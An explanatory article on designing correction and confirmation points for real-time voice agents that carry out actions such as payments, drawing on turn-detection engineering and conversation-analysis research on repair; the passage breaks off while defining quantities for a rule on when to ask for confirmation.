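# Designing interruption and repair points for real-time voice agents that take actions

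## How a voice agent turns speech into action

A voice agent is a program that talks with a user and carries out tasks for them. It takes in speech, works out what the speaker wants, has other software do it, and reports the result aloud. The voice assistants of the 2010s mostly set timers and played music, so a misheard request wasted a few seconds of the user's time. The agents on sale in late 2026 book tables, change flights and place orders, and their mistakes can cost money or take a phone call to undo.

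Someone typing to a chatbot can delete a word or reread a figure before pressing send. The chatbot receives nothing until then, and pressing send signals both that the message is complete and that the writer stands by it. Speech has no equivalent signal, so a voice agent receives the words as the speaker produces them, slips included, and has to estimate from the sound and the wording whether more is coming.

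Suppose a customer tells a banking agent, "Send four hundred pounds to Dan, no, to Dana." In a typed message, the customer would have deleted "Dan" before the bank saw it. In speech, the agent hears the first six words before the correction, and they form a complete, plausible instruction to pay the wrong person.

### Cascaded systems

The older way to build a voice agent is as a cascaded system, a chain of separate programs in which each one works on the output of the one before. For the payment to Dana, the chain runs roughly like this:

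1. The microphone streams audio to the system in short slices. A voice activity detector, a small and fast model, labels each slice as speech or as something else.
2. A turn detector looks for the end of the user's turn. The simplest kind is a timer: once silence has lasted longer than a set threshold, the turn counts as over. The moment at which the system makes that judgement is the endpoint.
3. A speech recogniser converts the audio into text.
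4. A large language model reads the text together with the earlier conversation and interprets it: a transfer, four hundred pounds, a payee called Dana.
5. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that makes another program do something. Here it would name a payment function and fill in an amount, a currency and a payee. Writing the call moves no money. The surrounding application reads it, checks it and passes it to the bank's payment service, which returns a result.
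6. The language model composes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it out: "I've sent four hundred pounds to Dana."

Most of the trouble comes from the second step, detecting when the user has finished speaking. Uberti and Malkani (2026), writing from the perspective of the engineers who build ChatGPT's voice mode, explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a detector that fires too soon cuts the user off, while one that fires too late makes the agent feel sluggish because the language model cannot start until then. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), a short pause for thought or a noise in the room can be mistaken for the end of a turn. In one of the simulated customer-service calls that Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) ran against commercial voice models for *τ-Voice*, Google's Gemini Live interrupted a caller with a greeting halfway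 through the word "problems".

Newer detectors consider the speaker's words as well as the silence. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this semantic endpointing in *Voice Agents*, their November survey of the field. Such a detector would keep waiting after "Send four hundred pounds to" because the sentence is plainly incomplete. It helps much less after "Send four hundred pounds to Dan", because the sentence could end there, and most sentences like it do.

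The chain has other drawbacks. Each stage adds delay, and a plain transcript omits tone and pacing, so the language model gets no sign that the customer's voice faltered on "Dan". Xu and colleagues point out that one wrong name or number can change the whole operation, even when the recogniser gets every other word right. But each stage also leaves a record, so an engineer investigating a payment to the wrong person can check the transcript, then the tool call, and find where "Dana" was lost.

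### Full-duplex models

Speech-to-speech models came between the cascade and the newest systems. They take in audio and produce audio without an intermediate transcript. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked this way. It answered faster and kept the tone of voice, but a turn detector still determined when the model could begin and could still misjudge a pause.

A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* traces this type of model to Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024. Moshi processes the user's audio and its own as parallel streams, alongside a third stream of internal text. Xu and colleagues give its theoretical delay as about 160 milliseconds. OpenAI's GPT-Live, which has powered ChatGPT Voice since July 2026, has no separate turn detector in the audio path. Instead, the model chooses many times a second whether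 to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt, or call a tool.

In a system like GPT-Live, audio flows in continuously, and the model may say "mm-hm" while the customer is still talking. When the model's output marks a request as needing outside work, GPT-Live delegates it to a second, slower model or to the developer's own software. That backend interprets the conversation so far and writes the tool call. The application checks permissions, the payment service runs, and the result returns to the voice model, which puts it into words. The conversation continues throughout, because Uberti and Malkani put delegation on a separate, asynchronous path to keep slow tools from holding up the audio.

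This is clearly better for the listener, but it creates a problem for someone correcting a payment, because the conversation and the action now run separately. OpenAI warns in its developer guide to delegation that interrupting the spoken conversation does not stop the backend work. A customer who cuts in with "no, to Dana" may silence the agent at once while the payment to Dan goes ahead.

The system still has to judge when a request is complete, but with ChatGPT's voice model that job has moved to a server. Much of the software around the model still needs separate messages, so the server infers who has the floor from partial transcripts and timing. It treats the newest message as provisional, since the text, the timing and even the speaker may change as more audio comes in, and finalises it only once one speaker has held the floor long enough. Uberti and Malkani therefore keep two versions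 of the conversation: a speculative one for the screen, where revisions are tolerable, and an authoritative one for the record.

Outside developers face the same uncertainty with less help. GPT-Live sends them time-stamped transcript fragments, but no event marks a completed turn, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*. When a developer runs the backend, the signal for a delegated task does not contain the user's words, so the application has to reconstruct the request from the fragments. If the correction "no, to Dana" has not yet arrived, the application will reconstruct a request to pay Dan.

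### Products in late 2026

OpenAI opened GPT-Live to outside developers in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), Yelp uses it to answer restaurants' phones and take reservations and food orders, and another early customer uses it to talk with patients and book appointments. ChatGPT Voice can also operate the user's computer through the desktop app. Speak, a language-tutoring company, found in early tests that GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80% less often than turn-based systems had. This is good evidence about how it handles pauses in conversation, but weak evidence about whether a user's correction will reach an action, such as a payment, in time.

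Google released Gemini 4 Live on 2 December 2026, succeeding September's Gemini 3.8 Live. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* that the new model responds more than three times faster. It runs in the Gemini app, Search and Google's coding tool Antigravity. The 3.8 models already let conversation continue during a tool call by default, according to the documentation of Pipecat, a toolkit for building voice agents. Google had therefore separated talk from action, as OpenAI did.

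xAI has offered a Grok voice agent to developers since December 2025. Ray and colleagues tested it beside earlier OpenAI and Google models on 278 tasks, among them returns, flight changes, cancellations and billing inquiries. They call all three services full-duplex, because audio streams in both directions at once, yet all three used voice activity detection to manage turns. OpenAI keeps the term for models that do the turn-taking themselves. A designer who reads "full-duplex" on a product page should check which of the two it means, since the first kind still has a silence timer inside it. The line blurs from the other side as well: GPT-Live offers optional turn detection to developers who want explicit turns.

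Some companies handle part of the task without speech. Square, which makes payment equipment for shops and restaurants, sells a kiosk that converts spoken requests into orders from the restaurant's menu. PYMNTS's *Block’s Dessa Fixes the Conversation, Not the Checkout* (2026) notes that customers then pay by conventional means. Paying is a separate, deliberate act, so in effect it serves as the send button that a spoken request lacks.

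### The endpoint and the commit point

Three moments matter in any spoken request, though everyday language tends not to distinguish them. The first is when the user actually stops speaking (*t*_stop). The second is the endpoint, when the system judges that the user has stopped. The third is the commit point, after which the action takes effect outside the conversation, such as when money leaves the account or the restaurant's booking system records the reservation.

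Xu and colleagues write *t*_end for the estimated endpoint and *t*_commit for the time at which the system lets its current interpretation determine lasting state or consequential behaviour. Commitment in this sense includes saving a preference to memory, building a plan, and releasing a request for execution. For a payment, the last of these is the one that matters, and *t*_commit below means the moment the transfer takes effect.

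An endpoint is an estimate, based on sound and language, that the person has finished speaking. A commitment is a decision that the system has enough evidence and authority to act. A system may therefore start reasoning before *t*_end, as long as it can discard the work, and it may wait well past *t*_end to establish who spoke or which Dana the customer meant. In many simple designs, the endpoint triggers the tool call directly, so *t*_commit trails *t*_end only by processing time, but this is the designer's choice. In GPT-Live, for instance, OpenAI leaves permissions and confirmations to the application, so the developer sets the commit point regardless of what the voice model does.

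A timeline shows why the gap matters. Suppose the customer finishes saying "Dan" after 1.8 seconds, pauses for half a second, then takes 0.8 seconds to say "no, to Dana". Two agents listening to this both need 0.8 seconds to complete the transfer after the endpoint, and differ only in how much silence they require. The timings are invented but not extreme.

| Time (seconds) | Customer | Agent with a 0.4-second silence threshold | Agent with a 0.8-second silence threshold |
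|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–1.8 | "Send four hundred pounds to Dan" | Listening | Listening |
| 2.2 | Silent | *t*_end: treats the request as complete | Listening |
| 2.3 | Begins "no, to Dana" | Preparing a payment to Dan | Listening |
| 3.0 | Still saying "Dana" | *t*_commit: £400 goes to Dan | Listening |
| 3.1 | *t*_stop: finishes | Too late to prevent the payment | Listening |
| 3.9 | Silent | | *t*_end: treats the request as complete |
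| 4.7 | Silent | | *t*_commit: £400 goes to Dana |

With the slower agent, a correction that arrives up to 3.9 seconds becomes part of the request. Between 3.9 and 4.7 seconds, a correction can still work, but it has to reach a tool call that the agent is preparing or has already sent. After 4.7 seconds the money has moved, and the only remedy is a compensating action, a second action that offsets the first, such as asking for the money back.

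The faster agent makes an ordinary detection error by placing its endpoint before *t*_stop. The user begins saying "no" 0.7 seconds before the commit point, so the microphone picks up the warning in time, but does not finish saying the new payee's name until 0.1 seconds after the money has gone. At 3.0 seconds the agent therefore has enough information to stop the payment but not to correct it, and it can stop the payment only if newly heard speech can block a pending action. Xu and colleagues cite tests on recorded speech in which a real model did much the same, committing to the speaker's first intention before the self-correction arrived.

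A longer silence threshold would help this customer, but it would add 0.4 seconds to every turn of every call. It would not help a customer who says "Send four hundred pounds to Dan", waits, hears "Sending that to Dan now", and only then notices the mistake.

Faster models narrow the gap further. On a benchmark of 900 tool-use cases that Xu and colleagues describe, a full-duplex system called DuplexSLA took 0.65 seconds on average to produce its tool calls, while a cascaded system took 2.77 seconds. The cascaded system was more accurate, at 91% against 86%. The benchmark checked only whether the calls matched the expected function and arguments and executed no real payments, so it did not directly measure payment outcomes. But if a 2.77-second delay followed the hasty endpoint in the table, the agent would make the payment at about 5 seconds, nearly two seconds after the customer had finished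 saying "Dana". Slow systems gave people time to change their minds, although no one designed them to. An engineer who removes the delay has to add that time back deliberately.

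## How people correct each other in conversation

People often revise their words as they talk, like the customer who said "Send four hundred pounds to Dan, no, to Dana." They do it at a few predictable places. An engineer who has to add delay back into a fast agent can start by looking at where human listeners leave time for a correction, and how much.

Most of the evidence comes from conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk. The sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson worked from tapes of phone calls, family dinners and group therapy sessions. Their transcripts mark cut-off words and stretched sounds, and give the length of silences to the tenth of a second.

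### How listeners know that a turn is ending

In most conversations one person talks at a time, although nobody has settled beforehand who will speak, in what order or for how long. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, explain this with units of talk and a short set of rules. A unit can be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word. While it is under way, listeners can tell roughly what it will take to finish it, which the three call projection. At each possible finish, the rules apply in order:

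1. If the speaker has already picked who goes next, for example by asking someone a question, that person should speak.
2. Otherwise anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may carry on, and the rules apply again at the end of the next unit.

"Send four hundred pounds to Dan" is a complete unit addressed to the agent, so under the first rule the agent can answer as soon as the customer has said "Dan" without being rude. The customer can still correct the name, because the need to repair can override the ordinary rules of turn-taking. The agent's answer and the customer's correction both belong in the transition space, the moment around the possible end of a turn when another speaker may start.

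The transition space is short. Stivers and colleagues (2009) timed answers to yes/no questions in video recordings of ten languages. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives their average gap as 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 milliseconds for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers. Answers came sooner when they confirmed what the questioner had asked, and when the questioner was looking at the other person. *Human turn-taking development* cites a more recent comparison of 24 languages that found an average gap between turns of 59 milliseconds.

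These averages don't hold everywhere. In recordings of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, about half of all silences lasted longer than 0.9 seconds, and the gap between question and answer averaged 0.75 seconds across 62 cases. *Expanded transition spaces* takes these figures as support for some cultural variation in timing, but cautions that the methods differed from those of Stivers and colleagues. A voice agent with a silence threshold tuned on English speakers may cut off people used to longer pauses.

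A gap of 200 milliseconds is too short for someone to hear the silence and then think of a reply. Levinson and Torreira (2015) explain why in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*. Some consonants contain up to 180 milliseconds of silence, so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise that the speaker has stopped. Choosing between two prepared replies takes another 350, so the listener would need 550 milliseconds to respond, yet 70–82% of responses arrive within 500. Preparing even one new word takes 600 milliseconds or more. Listeners must therefore be planning their reply while the other person is still talking. *Timing in Conversation* gives the example of a café customer who needs to hear little more than "What can …?" to know that the barista is ready for the order.

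A silence timer has to wait for the sound to stop, and silence is a poor sign that the speaker has finished. Levinson and Torreira report that pauses before the same speaker continues are on average about 140 milliseconds longer than gaps before a different speaker starts. So a long silence is, if anything, a sign that the speaker may have more to say.

A human listener planning a reply from the words so far would also plan one about Dan. But people can easily drop a half-planned sentence, and even saying "OK, to Dan" aloud commits nobody to anything. They can safely answer in a fifth of a second because their replies don't transfer money.

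### Where repair happens

Conversation analysts use "repair" for whatever speakers do to fix a problem in speaking, hearing or understanding. Repair is broader than correction because it includes searching for a forgotten name and rewording something that was already fine, as when a speaker begins "the bell r-" and restarts with "the doorbell rang". Speakers also let obvious mistakes pass. A designer therefore can't treat every rewording as a sign of error, or the lack of a correction as proof that the words were right.

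*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) distinguishes who starts a repair from who completes it. A repair is self-initiated if the speaker whose words caused the trouble starts it, and other-initiated if the listener does. Even when the listener starts the repair, the original speaker usually completes it.

Speakers' first chance to repair a problem is in the same turn where it occurs. Most self-initiated repairs start in that turn, and the great majority of those also finish there. For example, one speaker says "Bill", breaks off, replaces it with "Bud" and completes the sentence, and the listener simply answers "yes". Speakers usually cut off a word, stretch a sound or say "uh" before the repair. None of these signs is conclusive. For example, people also stretch the last word of a finished turn.

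Speakers can also correct themselves in the transition space, after a turn that sounded complete, which is difficult for an endpoint detector to handle. At a family dinner in the 1977 data, someone says "He's stage manager" and, after two seconds in which nobody speaks, says the man is actually the first assistant. Either of the agents in the earlier timeline would have treated the first version as final.

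Corrections in this position can be very short. One speaker ends a sentence with "sell" and adds only "to buy," without naming the word being replaced. Another speaker names it: "Not terra cotta. Terrazzo." Software that receives "to buy" or "to Dana" as new text has to work out which part of the earlier request the correction changes.

A speaker may still correct themselves after a listener says "mm-hm". In one call, a woman says that a man is going to make his own paintings, hears "Mm hm", and then changes it to "I mean his own frames". The "Mm hm" is a backchannel, which shows that someone is listening without claiming the turn. A developer should not treat a full-duplex agent's "mm-hm" as the end of the user's request.

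The listener can prompt a repair in the next turn by asking something like "Who?" or "Met whom?". Listeners very rarely interrupt to do this. They wait until the speaker's turn could be complete, and often a little longer.

### Corrections that follow a reply

Sometimes neither person notices that the listener has misunderstood until the listener replies. The first speaker then corrects the misunderstanding. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) calls this correction third position repair, and *Third turn repair* describes it as the most common kind of repair that begins after the listener's turn.

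A call to a fire department, one of Schegloff's examples, goes through several of the positions in a few seconds:

1. The dispatcher asks what house number the caller gave. This question is the trouble source.
2. The caller answers, "No phone. No." The reply shows that the caller has taken the question to be about a telephone.
3. The dispatcher says, "Sir?" This is other-initiated repair, and it doesn't specify what was wrong with the answer.
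4. The caller repeats that there is no phone at all.
5. The dispatcher says, "No I mean the uh house number". This is third position repair, aimed at the original question.
6. The caller gives the number, 3801, and the dispatcher repeats it.

The correction comes in the fifth turn because "Sir?" and its answer came in between. It still counts as third position, which means that it follows a reply that exposed a misunderstanding, however many turns that takes. On a radio phone-in, a teenager's correction came a page and a half of transcript after the remark it concerned, because the host had not shown how he understood the remark until then.

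The dispatcher could catch the mistake because the caller said "phone". If the caller had answered just "No", the dispatcher would have had much less to go on. Likewise, a customer can notice and correct a wrong name when an agent says "Sending four hundred pounds to Dan", but has no sign of the mistake if the agent says only "All done" or works silently.

Schegloff finds that third position repairs have up to four parts, nearly always in the same order: an opening "no"; an acceptance of what the other person has just said, used mostly when they have apologised or made an excuse; a rejection of the misunderstanding, such as "I don't mean" followed by the wrong reading; and the repair itself, usually introduced by "I mean". Any of the parts can be missing. The repair may repeat the original words more clearly, contrast them with the wrong reading, rephrase them, make them more specific or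 explain them, so it won't always contain a value that can directly replace the one in a tool call field.

The opening "no" marks the start of a repair, and Schegloff argues that it should not be heard as disagreement. After a yes/no question, however, "no" would sound like an answer. In one recording, Kathy teases two guests about dressing up to see her, and one of them asks whether she doesn't recognise his uniform. She replies, "Yes. No, I meant Frieda". The "yes" answers his question and the "no" starts her repair. A customer could easily do the same when an agent asks, "Shall I send four hundred pounds to Dan?" Software that releases the payment at "yes" would act before the correction arrived.

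In fourth position, the listener realises from what the first speaker says next that they misunderstood. For example, a civil defence director phones a truck yard to speak to its manager, Phil, but the manager's son, also called Phil, answers. The director greets him as "Phil" and asks about requests for trucks, and the son then says, "Oh you want my daddy." He had heard the name correctly, but it fitted two people, as a payee's name can. Schegloff found only a handful of fourth position repairs, and attributes their rarity to how many problems the earlier positions catch.

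People don't always take the chance to correct a misunderstanding. On another call, Betty asks whether Ann's husband has been playing golf, and Ann answers as if the question were about herself. Betty offers sympathy, waits, and asks about the husband again as though for the first time. Schegloff points out that a speaker who lets a misunderstanding go may appear to have accepted it. He also argues that an understanding that goes unchallenged through all these positions can usually count as agreed, though he calls the test less than foolproof. This standard is reasonable for conversation but weak for a payment, because the customer may have stayed quiet for any number of reasons.

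### Why speakers do most of the correcting

Schegloff and colleagues found that speakers correct themselves far more often than listeners correct them. They call this a preference, a term that describes how conversation is organised rather than what people want. Part of their explanation is that the speaker gets two chances to make a repair, during the turn and in the transition space at its end, before the listener gets one, and most repairs are finished by then.

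Listeners add to the imbalance because they tend to hold back past the end of the speaker's turn when they spot a problem, which gives the speaker extra time to fix it. When they do speak, they usually point out the problem and let the speaker correct it, even if they know the answer. For example, in a game between three children, Steven has to count to ten and says "eleven" instead of "seven". The other two wait for him to finish before they question it, and let him supply the right number.

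Listeners also usually leave errors uncorrected because, if they understand the speaker well enough to make the correction, they can simply reply. Between friends this saves time. But if an agent did the same with a payment, it would decide that "Dan" meant "Dana", and the customer might never learn that it had made a choice.

Listeners do sometimes correct a speaker outright. Schegloff and colleagues found that these corrections were often softened into a question, such as "You mean narrow?", or made as a joke. They noticed them more between parents and children, though on limited data. *Repair* likewise describes correction by the listener as the least common form of repair and often hesitant. However, Kendrick (2015), in *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, found that listeners' corrections typically came quickly, with a median gap of 274 milliseconds, and cites a survey of Finnish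 conversation that found no special softening. Kendrick timed only 12 such corrections, so the finding about speed is only suggestive, while the evidence that they are rare is stronger.

It is safer for an agent to phrase its best guess as a question. "To Dana?" takes little longer to say than a direct correction and lets the customer decide.

### How long listeners wait, and what they ask

Kendrick measured the delay before other-initiated repair in 19 video recordings of English-speaking friends and relatives, totaling 9 hours and 20 minutes. The recordings contained 222 cases, about one every 2.5 minutes, of which 169 were suitable for timing. Kendrick compared these with 169 answers to yes/no questions from the same recordings.

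| What the listener did | Cases | Median gap (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a yes/no question | 169 | 339 |
| Started any kind of repair | 169 | 721 |
| Pointed to a specific problem, as in "Who?" | 116 | 633 |
| Signalled a problem without locating it, as in "What?" | 53 | 787 |

Listeners most often started repair after about 700 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for answers. Schegloff and colleagues had explained the delay as a chance for the speaker to fix the problem first. Kendrick's recordings suggest other reasons too. One man asks, "Buy some what", and then says "lemonade" before anyone can tell him; he was evidently still working out what he had heard. In other cases the listener uses the time to look puzzled. Whatever the reason, the delay gives the speaker nearly half a second more to fix the problem. During a game of Monopoly, a player asks for "the thing I need",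 gets no reply for 540 milliseconds, and adds "Over there". After another 438 milliseconds he says "The reds", and his opponent understands.

Copying the 700-millisecond figure into a phone agent would be a mistake, because Kendrick's speakers were face to face. An earlier study of 32 cases on the telephone, which Kendrick cites, found a median delay of only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Kendrick doubts that result because the researcher timed the gaps by ear and didn't compare them with other turns. But timing by ear tends to make gaps seem longer, so it would not explain why these were so short. The 700 milliseconds is also how long listeners wait, and Kendrick says research is still needed on how long speakers take to start correcting themselves in the transition space.

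In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied how, and how often, listeners start repair in 12 languages from five continents, including Argentine Sign Language. They counted 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours of informal conversation, or one every 1.4 minutes. At the rates in these two studies, a five-minute chat would contain two to four cases. Calls to a bank may differ, but a designer should expect requests for repair to be routine.

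Three formats accounted for about 92% of the cases, and all 12 languages had all three. With an open request, such as "Huh?" or "Sorry?", the listener indicates only that something went wrong. With a restricted request, the listener asks about one part, as in "Send it to who?" With a restricted offer, the listener proposes an answer and asks the speaker to confirm it, as in "To Dana?"

Listeners generally asked for clarification as specifically as they could. The estimated chance of an open request, such as "Huh?", was 39% in good conditions, but 78% when noise had interfered with the original turn and 76% when the listener had been busy with something else. A specific question takes the listener more words but spares the speaker from repeating everything. On average, the question and its answer together lasted about as long as the turn they repaired.

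An agent can ask a specific question whenever the recogniser is confident about most of a request. If only the name is unclear, asking "Dan or Dana?" shows the customer that the agent has the amount and the action right. Asking "Sorry, could you repeat that?" makes the customer say everything again, and the recogniser may get the amount wrong this time.

### When two people talk at once

Overlap is common but short. In the corpora that Levinson and Torreira review, around 40% of changes of speaker involve some overlap, but they calculate that overlapping talk takes up less than 5% of the total. People don't notice an overlap of less than about 120 milliseconds.

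Most overlap starts near a possible end of turn, as the rules would predict. Two people may start at once, since the first to start gets the turn. A speaker may stretch the last word, so a well-timed reply arrives early. Or the speaker may add something after the point at which the turn could have ended. Asked "What's your name again please sir", a caller in the data of Sacks and colleagues begins "F. T. Galloway" before the other speaker has finished saying "please sir". Jefferson examined this last kind of overlap closely in a 1973 paper. The listener in such cases has predicted the ending correctly and has no wish to interrupt.

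Other overlaps help the speaker. A listener may say "mm-hm" during a long story, or finish a sentence for someone who is searching for a word. Speakers talk through the "mm-hm" and often welcome the finished sentence. When two people both want the turn, one usually drops out quickly. If neither does, they compete syllable by syllable, slowing down, getting louder or repeating themselves until one gives way. Levinson and Torreira take this account from Schegloff (2000).

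A correction can also begin in the middle of the reply it corrects. In Schegloff's recordings from a civil defence headquarters, a press officer asks an engineer which ones are closed. He is still pointing out shelters when she cuts in to say "I mean on the roads." He stops, says "Oh!", and starts again with street names. In a voice agent this would be barge-in, user speech that begins while the agent is speaking. The engineer both stopped talking and abandoned his answer, which an agent needs to do as separate steps. A later part of the design has to supply a classifier that can tell such a correction from a friendly "mm-hm".

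### What silence can mean

Silence after a question or a proposal often signals trouble. Levinson and Torreira give the example of a telephone caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday. After two seconds of silence, the caller answers his own question, saying "Probably not."

Studies with larger samples support his claim. Once a gap exceeds about 300 milliseconds, an unqualified yes becomes less likely, and gaps of 700 milliseconds or more are associated with refusals and other unwelcome replies. In experiments, people began to expect such a reply when the gap reached 600 milliseconds.

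Suppose an agent says, "I'll send four hundred pounds to Dan," and goes ahead if it hears nothing for a second. In ordinary conversation, that second of silence would make a listener less sure that the answer was yes. The customer may be working out who Dan is, checking a balance, or talking to someone else in the room. They may also be happy with the transfer and see no need to reply. The agent can't tell which from silence alone, which is a good reason to be careful about treating it as consent. How long an agent should wait after announcing an action is a separate design decision.

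Silence from the agent causes problems too. In the DuplexSLA comparison, the cascaded system took more than two seconds to produce a tool call, and two seconds of silence was enough for the telephone caller to assume a "no". A customer who hears nothing for that long may think the agent misheard, and repeat or rephrase the request. If the first request is still running, the agent could end up with two payments to make. A brief "One moment" would show that the agent had heard something, though the customer still couldn't tell whether it had the right name.

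### How much of this carries over to machines

None of these recordings involved a voice agent, but some of the findings should still apply to conversations with one. People cut themselves off and replace a name because they compose sentences as they speak, and they will do that whoever is listening. Other habits depend on the listener. People may feel less need to be tactful with a machine, or less confident that it will understand "no, the other one".

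For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues analysed recordings from month-long trials of Amazon's Echo speaker in people's homes, made during activities such as family dinners. When a request failed, people tried it again with different wording or delivery, and sometimes someone else at the table took over. The family did nearly all of the repair. The Echo seldom gave them a reply that located the problem, so they had to guess what to change. The researchers questioned whether "conversational" was the right word for the device.

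That evidence comes from older machines that took one command at a time. Agents that listen while they speak could allow much more of the human pattern. But Ray and colleagues used simulated callers in their tests, so the results can't show how real customers choose between interrupting, waiting and giving up.

A phone agent also misses visual cues. In one of Kendrick's recordings, a woman mentions a place called Merrow. Her friend raises her eyebrows and turns down the corners of her mouth for about half a second, and the speaker offers "Guildford" instead, though no one has mentioned a problem. With no camera or body, the agent can't see or make such an expression, so it has to say when it is unsure.

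The table below lists the positions, with the customer as the speaker and the agent as the listener. The timings come from conversations between people, and the design requirements follow from those timings.

| Repair position | Typical timing between people | What the agent must do to leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn: "to Dan, no, to Dana" | Before the turn ends, often just after a cut-off or "uh" | Treat every word as provisional and use the latest version |
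| Transition space: "to Dan." Pause. "To Dana." | No reliable average; single cases at about 0.5 and 2 seconds | Keep the action cancellable after the endpoint, and attach short fragments to the earlier request |
| After a backchannel: "mm-hm", then "I mean Dana" | As soon as the customer resumes | Keep the request open after the agent's own "mm-hm" |
| Listener's next turn: the agent asks "Dan or Dana?" | Most often about 0.7 seconds after the turn, face to face in English | Ask about the doubtful part, and hold the action until the customer answers |
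| Third position: "No, I mean Dana", after the agent's reply | During or just after the reply that reveals the mistake, which may come many turns later | Name the payee and amount in the reply, listen while speaking, and pass the correction to the action as well as the conversation |
| Fourth position: the agent realises its mistake from a later remark | After the customer's follow-up; rare | Check new remarks against earlier interpretations, say what has changed, and stop or offset the action |

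## Deciding which actions need a chance for correction

An agent that left all of those positions open for every request would be tiresome to use. Customers don't want to confirm a request for a bank balance, and they don't need time to reconsider before a song starts. The designer therefore starts by listing every tool the agent can call and working out how much harm each would do if it ran on words the customer was about to take back.

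### Four classes of action

The simplest inventory divides tools into those with side effects and those without. Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) sorted tools this way by hand in *Speculative Interaction Agents*. Tools that only read information could run while the user was still talking, but tools that changed anything had to wait for a signal that the request was complete. The team took the idea from computer processors, which buffer a write to memory until the instruction behind it is certain to go ahead.

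Two columns are enough to decide what may run early. They don't help with how much protection a change deserves, because skipping a song and sending £400 are both changes. Four classes separate them:

| Class | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Changes nothing, and tells no outsider anything private | Checking a balance, looking up opening hours |
| Freely reversible | The agent can restore the earlier state completely, at no cost to anyone | Playing a song, setting a timer, saving a draft |
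| Reversible at a cost | Someone can restore the earlier state, but it takes money, time or goodwill | Cancelling a flight for a fee, changing an order the kitchen has started |
| Final | Nobody on the customer's side can restore the earlier state | Sending money to another person's account, deleting a file that has no backup |

A final action may still have a remedy. For example, Dan might return the £400 if the bank asks. But that depends on Dan's goodwill, and the agent has no tool that can guarantee it.

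A call's class depends on its effect, so calls to the same tool can fall into different classes. Cancelling a hotel room may be free until 48 hours before arrival and cost the price of one night after that. A function called "update booking" might correct the spelling of a guest's name or give up the last available room in town. If a call has several effects, such as reserving a table and texting the other guests, it takes the class of its worst effect.

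### Borderline cases

It is safest to classify a message as final once it is delivered, even in apps that let the sender delete it, because the recipient may have already read it or seen it in a notification. Some email services offer an "undo" button for a few seconds after the user presses send, but it works by delaying sending until that time is up. This moves the commit point later but doesn't make a sent email reversible.

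A held booking is freely reversible while the hold lasts, provided the restaurant takes no deposit and releases the table automatically. It becomes reversible at a cost when the hold turns into a confirmed reservation with a cancellation fee. Swaps need more care. When an airline's system moves a customer from the 6 p.m. flight to the 8 p.m. one, it may release the first seat before the customer has finished saying "no, keep the six". The agent can cancel the new seat, but someone else may have bought the old one.

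Some searches also belong in the final class, although they change no record that the customer can see. Suppose a customer asks an agent whether a relative's medication is in stock, and the agent sends the relative's name and the drug to an outside pharmacy. The customer can't undo that disclosure. A developer who tested only for side effects could easily mark this search as safe to run early, and a misheard name or an unfinished sentence could then disclose the wrong person's details before the request was complete. A credit search has a similar problem if it leaves a mark on the applicant's file. The read-only class in the table therefore has a second condition, about what the call reveals and to whom.

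Saved preferences can seem more reversible than they are. A customer can store or delete "always pay Dan from the joint account" in a moment, but the preference is freely reversible only until another action relies on it. Xu and colleagues point out that information stored in one conversation can influence an action long after the circumstances have changed. An agent that mentions a stored preference when it uses one, as in "from the joint account, as usual", gives the customer another chance to catch a mistake.

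Permission is a separate issue from understanding. Xu and colleagues note that even a correctly recognised speaker may lack the authority to start a particular operation. A child who says "yes" to "Shall I order it?" confirms that the agent heard correctly, but the parent whose card will be charged hasn't agreed to the purchase. The application should check who is speaking and what they are allowed to do before the agent checks whether it understood the request.

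### Acting, announcing or asking

After interpreting a request, an agent can respond in three ways. It can act at once and report the result. It can announce what it is about to do and give the customer a set time to object, called the hold window. Or it can ask for explicit confirmation and do nothing until the customer answers.

The classes suggest a default for each tool. Read-only and freely reversible actions can usually run immediately. For many actions that take effort or money to reverse, the agent can announce what it is doing, and it should normally ask before taking an irreversible action. These defaults may need adjusting because the burden of reversal ranges from trivial to ruinous, and because an agent has less reason to ask when it is almost certainly right than when it is guessing.

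In *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, Paek and Horvitz (2000) described how a machine could choose a response when it might have misunderstood the speaker. They built two prototypes at Microsoft, one that changed PowerPoint slides on spoken command and another that did some of the work of a front-desk receptionist. Both estimated the probability of several kinds of misunderstanding, then chose the response with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The options included carrying out the request, declaring an intention before acting, asking for confirmation, asking for a repeat, waiting for more information, and ignoring speech meant for someone else.

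In one example, a visitor told the automated receptionist, "Hi! I'm here to visit Fred Smith. Can you contact him?" The speech recogniser misheard the second sentence as "way you contact in". The system still recognised enough to rate a visit as very likely, and it replied that it would call Fred Smith right away. Another visitor mentioned a friend on the third floor and wondered aloud whether to call him. The recogniser did badly again, but this time the most likely goal, asking for directions, had a probability of only about one half. The system said it might not have heard properly and asked the visitor to repeat the request.

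Paek and Horvitz illustrated their method with examples like these but did not report testing it against a simpler system, so it is unclear from their work how much better it would perform in practice. Their reasoning still applies directly to a modern agent with a list of tools.

### When a question is worth asking

A short rule follows from the same reasoning, although Paek and Horvitz do not state it in this form. It needs four quantities:

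- *p* is the probability that the agent has the request wrong.
- *d* is the share of those errors that a question would catch.
- *C* is the average cost of an error that goes through.
- *q* is the cost of asking, in time and irritation.
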